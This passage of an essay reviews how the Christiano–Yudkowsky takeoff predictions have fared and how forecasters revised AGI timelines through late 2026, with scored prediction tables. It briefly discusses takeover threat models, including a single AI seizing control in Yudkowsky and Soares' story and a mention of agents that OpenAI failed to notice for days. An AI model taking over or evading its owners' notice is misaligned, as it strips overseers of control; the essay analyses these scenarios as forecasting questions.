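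The 2025 IMO problems were unusually favorable to AI. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, who rated the hardest problems 50. Five of the 2025 problems were rated 25 or below, which had happened only once before since 2000, and the other was rated 50. Epoch AI concluded that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. If there had been the usual two hard problems, the same models might have won silver.

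I would not write the result off as luck, though, because AI has since solved open problems far beyond the Olympiad.

 

Christiano wrote in July 2025 that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He did underestimate that progress, although the exam that revealed this happened to be easy.

The bet is better evidence about when powerful AI will arrive than about how steep takeoff will be. Christiano had said in advance that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. The first increase seems sensible, but the second looks too large given how the gold came about. AI progressed quickly, from silver to gold in a year, but no single project got far ahead, since a third company, Harmonic, solved the same five problems as OpenAI and Google.

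### Scores for the other predictions

The tables list the other predictions from the transcripts and comments that are specific enough to score, with short ones quoted. Most are Christiano's because Yudkowsky made few, so counting hits and misses would be unfair to Christiano.

| Ability and research | Made by | Situation in December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistants will improve "the speed of coding very significantly before the end times" | Christiano | Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's merged code | Resolved: right |
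| AI will at some point make "(humans+AI) 2x as good at further AI progress" | Christiano | METR estimates a doubled pace at Anthropic, but not across the field | Leans right |
| The path to transformative AI will have "more work on it than 2021 language models" | Christiano | The leading models come from the field's best-funded line of research | Leans right |
| AI will "move slowly through the human range on many tasks" | Christiano | Mathematics went from Olympiad silver to the Riemann hypothesis in 28 months, while AI still falls short on much office work | Mixed |
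| Provers will solve 10% of IMO shortlist problems by late 2026, leaving out geometry and some inequalities | Christiano (median) | AI solved four of the five 2025 problems outside geometry | Resolved: too low |
| The compute needed for a given task will tend to fall "slower than 2x/year" | Christiano | Four of five published estimates for language models are 2.5 times a year or more | Leans wrong |
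| Doubling hardware is worth 3 months of progress, or about a year | Yudkowsky (3 months), Christiano (a year) | About 7.5 months if algorithms improve threefold a year, but estimates run from under 4 months to 20 | Open |

| Money and growth | Made by | Situation in December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from Codex, OpenAI's programming model, will start below $10 million a year and then double yearly | Christiano | Programming tools earn far more | Leans wrong: too low |
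| AI can get "up to a few $100B/year of revenue" fairly smoothly | Christiano | OpenAI and Anthropic together take in roughly $100 billion a year | Leans right |
| Nvidia "can't maintain that markup" | Christiano | Nvidia has become one of the world's most valuable companies | Leans wrong |
| Training runs will reach $1 billion | Christiano, who thought this likelier than Yudkowsky did | Estimates for the largest runs are $490 million to $700 million | Leans right |
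| Companion chatbots could be a "hundred-billion-dollar industry" by about 2031 | Yudkowsky, as a possibility | A leading company in the business went bankrupt | Leans wrong |
| World output will grow 10% in one year before the end | Christiano ("very likely") | No such growth yet | Open |
| Growth will exceed 10% for four years in a row before 2045 | Christiano (25%) | No such growth yet | Open |

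Christiano was usually right about the direction of change but often too cautious about its speed. The Codex forecast is the clearest example. Five doublings from $10 million in 2021 give $320 million in 2026. Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year by June, so the forecast would be too low even if programming brought in only 1% of that. Yudkowsky deserves some credit, because he had said that if he bet on a sudden rise in income, he would choose a lightly regulated business such as Codex.

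Yudkowsky's prediction about AI's total earnings was less accurate. He expected regulation to keep AI from earning much before the end, and he called Christiano's picture of trillions in investment and revenue "pretty darn prohibited" under his own model. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion. With Anthropic's June figure, the total is nearly $100 billion, which is still about a tenth of $1 trillion but already much more than a niche market would earn. Most of it comes from software that needs no regulator's approval.

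Investors are also paying for AI ahead of the returns, as Christiano expected. He said it would be surprising if research produced something worth far more than it had cost. According to The Next Web's November article "OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen", OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue.

Yudkowsky thought companion chatbots would cause a growing moral panic, and he was half right. Character.AI faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users before it announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported. In December, the company said a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform.

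### The output-doubling test

The best-known prediction from the debate is Christiano's criterion for slow takeoff, that world output will double over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Yudkowsky was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come first, as long as an AI consuming the solar system counted as the one-year doubling.

A takeoff can be less abrupt than the test suggests and still count as fast. If growth starts at 3% a year and the rate doubles annually, it goes to 6%, 12%, 24%, 48% and 96%. Output more than doubles over the four years ending with the 48% year, so the takeoff is slow. If the rate quadruples annually instead, it goes from 3% to 12%, 48% and 192%. Output grows only 76% in the four years before the 192% year, so the takeoff is fast, even though people would have seen two years of extraordinary growth first.

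Neither has begun. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, partly because of investment in AI, Axios reported in November. Even at that rate, world output would take more than 16 years to double. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its recent range.

Ordinary economic growth is weak evidence so far, but it will count for more if AI becomes much more capable and growth doesn't speed up. If AI automates its own research in 2027, as some forecasters now expect, a four-year doubling of economic output would probably have to overlap with the takeoff instead of coming before it. Christiano could then be right that AI improves gradually but wrong that the economy would speed up first.

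In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered Yudkowsky a bet on the 25% growth forecast. Yudkowsky would have won once the end of the world looked too close for four more years of growth, a condition Christiano admitted was unsatisfying.

### The scorecard of the 2008 debate

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the review of the older debate, also found few clear predictions to score. It concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better than Yudkowsky, though weighing the topics differently could make it a tie or a large win for Hanson. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc would fail and that AI would arrive before computer simulations of human brains. Hanson did better on the importance of computing power and on how easily AI projects would share improvements.

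Yudkowsky sees that record differently. He told Christiano that events from 2015 to 2020 had departed from Hanson's view even more than he had expected, and he counted this as his own mistake. His evidence was that simple methods had worked on a surprisingly wide range of tasks, as GPT-3 and AlphaGo's successors showed. The two assessments emphasize different questions. Yudkowsky predicted well how general and capable simple methods would become, and Hanson predicted well how much hardware they would need and how widely they would spread. The 2021 predictions have turned out similarly. Progress has been faster than Christiano expected, but it has also been expensive and shared among several companies.

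### Before and after AI does the research

Every prediction that has resolved concerns a period in which people still directed most AI research. Yudkowsky said that his more confident claims were about what happens after AI is well past human level. Christiano's successful predictions are therefore good evidence about the approach to that point, but weaker evidence about what follows it.

Their predictions about the later period did differ enough to test. Christiano imagined that AI might first double the speed of the whole field's research, double it again six months later, and again three months after that. Yudkowsky thought an AI that was mediocre at improving itself might come only a month, or even an hour, before one that was great at it.

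METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 may be the first of Christiano's doublings, although it covers only one company and AI probably caused only part of the speedup. On Christiano's illustrative schedule, the next doubling would come around April 2027 and the one after it around July. If the pace instead stayed near double for a long time and then rose manyfold within weeks, that would fit Yudkowsky's account much better. If the pace leveled off, both would have been wrong about how strongly AI progress speeds up further AI progress at this stage.

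## How have researchers changed their forecasts?

Since the 2021 debates, forecasters have mostly changed their minds about when powerful AI will arrive. They have changed their estimates of takeoff speed much less, and few have put a number on how concentrated takeoff will be. A forecaster can expect a later arrival without expecting a slower takeoff, or vice versa, though the two are easy to confuse.

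### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project has the best-documented record, because it publishes its old forecasts alongside its new ones. It became widely known in April 2025 for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group considered 2027 the most likely year (the mode), but their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

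AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives two members' median forecasts for the arrival of AGI, which the group defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 row includes a later shift of about a year and a half.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
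| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo changed his forecast most during 2020, from about 2050 to 2030. Eli Lifland changed his more slowly, partly because he suspected that people who already expect AI soon are more likely to work on AI safety. In 2022, he found that he had badly underestimated AI progress on two exams.

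Both moved later during 2025, and so did many others. The podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) describes how the first reasoning models made short forecasts popular early that year, before opinion shifted to longer forecasts than people had held at the start.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The forecast changed mainly because the group had decided that its old model overestimated how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated, and less because of new evidence about AI. Lifland still thought takeoff was likely to be quick, giving a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of full coding automation and a 60% chance that it would follow within three.

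Several newspapers compared the group's old mode with its new median, which made the delay look larger than it was. Subtracting one median date from another can also give a misleading estimate of takeoff speed. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland gives medians of about 2032 for full coding automation and 2035 for AGI, but a median gap between them of only about 1.25 years. In an invented example, suppose coding automation is equally likely in 2028, 2032 or 2040, and AGI has a two-in-three chance of following one year later and otherwise follows ten years later. The median for coding is 2032 and the median gap is one year, but the median for AGI is 2038. Subtracting the median dates would suggest a six-year takeoff, which the forecaster doesn't expect.

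### How closely has AI 2027 matched events?

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the events it places between April 2025 and January 2027 would take 32 months instead of 21, and the takeoff it places in 2027 would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

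The average combines very different results. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on a standard coding benchmark in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. The blog Second Thoughts objected that, by the group's own estimate, AI's uplift to research was only 17% of what the group had predicted, and that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centers. This was a good objection because faster research drives the scenario's takeoff.

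By spring, the group had begun moving its dates earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's time horizons had grown faster than the group expected. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower his estimate of what full coding automation requires, from AI completing three-year tasks 80% of the time to completing one-year tasks at the same rate.

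In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) tried extrapolating coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up a lab's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift was 2 times and guessed that full automation would correspond to 20 times. He assumed that the uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 would then take 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts full automation in May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested a doubling time closer to 3.5 months, which would move the date to November 2027.

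The August update moved the forecast dates slightly earlier but predicted a somewhat slower takeoff. The group had modeled AI as benefiting from better algorithms without a new system first being trained with them, and correcting this made very fast takeoffs less likely in the forecast.

### The November reversal

METR's November report that Anthropic's progress had doubled changed the group's dates far more. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

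All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company would prefer such an AI to the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave even odds of it arriving before 2029. The authors' estimates of the chance of AGI before 2028 now range from 35% to 65%. They estimate that AI's effect on research, previously among the measures furthest behind the scenario, is now five months ahead of it.

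Their forecasting methods give dates for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods start from data about one company, Anthropic. The earliest date comes from keeping only the simulated futures in the group's existing model that match METR's estimate. Those futures had looked very unlikely under the model, and the group couldn't settle on why the model had been wrong. Suppose a reader was 80% confident in the model, which gave a speedup this large a 4% chance, and the alternative gave it a 30% chance. If METR's estimate is right, the reader's confidence in the model should fall to about 35%.

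METR's estimate could also be too high. If the true value is at the low end of its range, the forecasters would have much less to explain. The authors also wrote quickly and warned of possible errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change their main conclusions.

The November update is more informative about when takeoff will begin than about how fast it will be. One of its methods predicts superintelligence within about a year, but only if better software can keep accelerating progress without more chips, which is still an open question.

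### Others who moved toward sooner or faster

Cotra's forecasts have changed a great deal. Her 2020 report compared AI training with the computation done by a human brain and gave a median forecast of 2050. A comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by Scott Alexander, which found that Cotra and Davidson had predicted spending and chip prices fairly well but had expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, when the actual rate was 200%. Over six years, those rates compound to 4.8-fold and 729-fold improvements, so the assumed rate understates the improvement by a factor of about 150.

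Cotra considers METR's November report the most important news about AI risk in about two years, more important than the Hugging Face attack. She is concerned about both the timing and speed of AI progress, because each gain in research productivity could bring the next one sooner.

In August 2025, Greenblatt first moved in the other direction, lowering the odds of fully automated AI research before 2028 because progress had not been unusually fast despite much more reinforcement learning. Full automation by then seemed to need a large advance that broke the trend. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at only about 6%.

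In spring 2026, Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research how he would revise his forecasts if Anthropic's staff were really getting a fourfold labor uplift. His median for full coding automation would fall from four years away to about 1.3, and his median for AI that matches human researchers would fall from five years to about 2.5. At the time, he thought the uplift was about 1.55-fold. He calculated that a fourfold uplift would make overall progress 1.75 times as fast, which is almost exactly what the AI Futures Project inferred from METR's report. Counted from November, the shorter medians would be early 2028 for coding and spring 2029 for research.

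Greenblatt explained that most of this shift would come from learning that AI was further along than he had thought, and little from expecting faster progress afterward.

Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, based this May 2026 forecast on public evidence, including several tests of research engineering:

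| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software problems | 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (2026) |
| Reproducing research papers' results | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| Machine-learning competitions | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |

AI was weaker at fine-tuning small language models, scoring 25% to 28% compared with 51% for human researchers. Clark argues that AI advances mostly through engineering, as people scale something up, find what breaks and fix it. An uncreative AI could therefore still improve itself, though more slowly than one with original ideas.

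Clark's main doubt was whether AI could be creative. A team had tried an AI model on about 700 open mathematics problems and gotten 13 solutions, only one of which the team found interesting. Five months after Clark's essay, OpenAI posted its results on hundreds of open problems. Those results weaken the doubt in mathematics, but they don't show that AI can choose a good research direction for a lab. Clark's employer also benefits if people believe the forecast.

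### Smooth progress and several leaders

Fewer people have publicly moved toward a gradual takeoff. One online commenter sympathetic to fast takeoff called the smooth progress so far "mildly surprising", but maintained that the discontinuity was always supposed to begin when AI could do AI research. The commenter was also willing to bet at 2 to 1 that Christiano's output test would fail, because AI was improving much faster than it was producing economic value.

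Lifland said on AXRP that his median estimate for the time from full coding automation to superintelligence was two years. He also gave about a 20% chance of a slow takeoff, in which this would take more than ten years.

In *AI 2027*, one American company dominates. Lifland said that three equally matched companies would be much better, but he expected whoever was ahead to build up advantages. In a fast takeoff, a two-month lead could mean a very wide gap in ability. The company with the best AI might also buy chips from its rivals, because the chips would be worth more to it.

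In its August review, the group found mixed results on concentration. In the scenario, Chinese models were about six months behind in mid-2026, and China's government had merged the country's AI projects by then. The group judged the six-month gap basically right but saw no sign of a merger.

The changes Christiano has published to his forecasts since 2023 are mostly about timing. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2023, he gave a 15% chance by 2030, and 40% by 2040, of AI that could build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy. He had earlier given transformative AI a 25% chance by 2040. The milestones differ, but the October 2023 forecast probably implies faster progress.

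In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They consider its arrival date very hard to predict, so the book offers little on timing that readers can check against events. Its illustrative story still has a single AI take over, as in the older scenario.

### The doubters

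In Interconnects, Lambert expects no fast takeoff because of the friction and complexity discussed earlier. He also thinks that AI could soon replace most remote workers and that two or three labs are becoming an oligopoly, views that people often assume conflict with doubts about a fast takeoff.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI's effects will be sudden. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing new methods, building useful products, and adopting those products. People and organizations change slowly, so adoption can take decades even if methods improve quickly. They also argue that there may be little room for AI to do far better than people at tasks such as forecasting and persuasion.

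The argument that AI will be adopted slowly is strong for hospitals and banks but much weaker for AI labs, which can use a new model as soon as they finish training it. Yudkowsky, too, expected slow adoption.

Hanson has kept to his 2008 position. In a 2023 essay, "AI Risk, Again", he argued that a sudden takeover requires several unlikely things to happen together, such as one system finding an enormous improvement that everyone else missed while its owners noticed nothing. The narrow leads among frontier labs support his view that one system is unlikely to get so far ahead. The agents that OpenAI failed to notice for days are a reason to be less confident that a system's owners would notice.

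AI academics have given much later dates in surveys, but their answers depend heavily on the question. AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey whose median date for AGI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Results also differed greatly between questions that asked for the chance of a milestone by a certain year and questions that asked for the year by which it would have a certain chance.

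Even the earlier date is about two decades later than the AI Futures Project's new forecasts. But the survey predates reasoning models, and the project doubts that most experts have thought much about forecasting AGI. It also cites an aggregate of forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold that gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030.

### Whose updates deserve weight?

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored about 18 months of forecasts. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in 6 to 18 months would have done well.

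| Forecast | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, above most others) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion a year (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion a year (*AI 2027*) | about $65 billion |
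| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | about 2054 (survey of AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The last prediction, the median from a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences, was 28 years too late. Todd also didn't expect such a result so soon, having given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Todd identifies two mistakes in his own forecasts. In early 2025, he set his estimates between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but the faster trend continued. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that has just doubled a low score may soon double it again.

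This record is a good reason to give less weight to superforecasters on near-term AI abilities, but it doesn't show that the boldest forecasts were right in general. Most of the predictions depended on whether the faster trend would last, so the misses are closer to one large error than to many independent ones. Todd's own median forecast for revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion a year, looks much too high. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

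Mowshowitz argues that anyone who changed their mind a great deal after METR's report had made a mistake earlier, since people inside the labs had been warning of this for some time. Todd's results give that argument some support. But company leaders benefit from optimistic forecasts, and outsiders had little way to check their claims until METR saw the data.

None of Todd's results tests how fast takeoff will be after AI does most of the research. Forecasters who were right about benchmarks have earned more trust about the next year or two than about that later period. The AI Futures Project did better than most in Todd's comparison, but its model gave less than a 4% chance to the result METR apparently found three months later. Its new dates are worth taking seriously, but they could be far too early or far too late.

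The table lists the main changes, with arrival and takeoff speed kept apart. None of these forecasters has published a comparable revision on concentration.

| Who | When | Question | Direction | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | August 2025 | Arrival | Less likely before 2028 | No very large jumps despite more reinforcement learning |
| Todd | End of 2025 | Arrival | Sooner | The faster trend since 2024 continued |
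| AI Futures Project | December 2025 | Arrival | Later | Corrections to its model |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2026 | Arrival | Sooner | Faster growth in time horizons |
| Clark | May 2026 | Arrival | Sooner | Tests of research engineering |
| Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead | August 2026 | Takeoff speed | Somewhat slower | New algorithms require new training runs |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Arrival | Much sooner | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
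| Cotra | November 2026 | Arrival and takeoff speed | Sooner and possibly faster | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
| Davidson | After METR's report | Arrival | Much sooner | A large rise in useful research labor |
| Davidson | After METR's report | Takeoff speed | Somewhat faster | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
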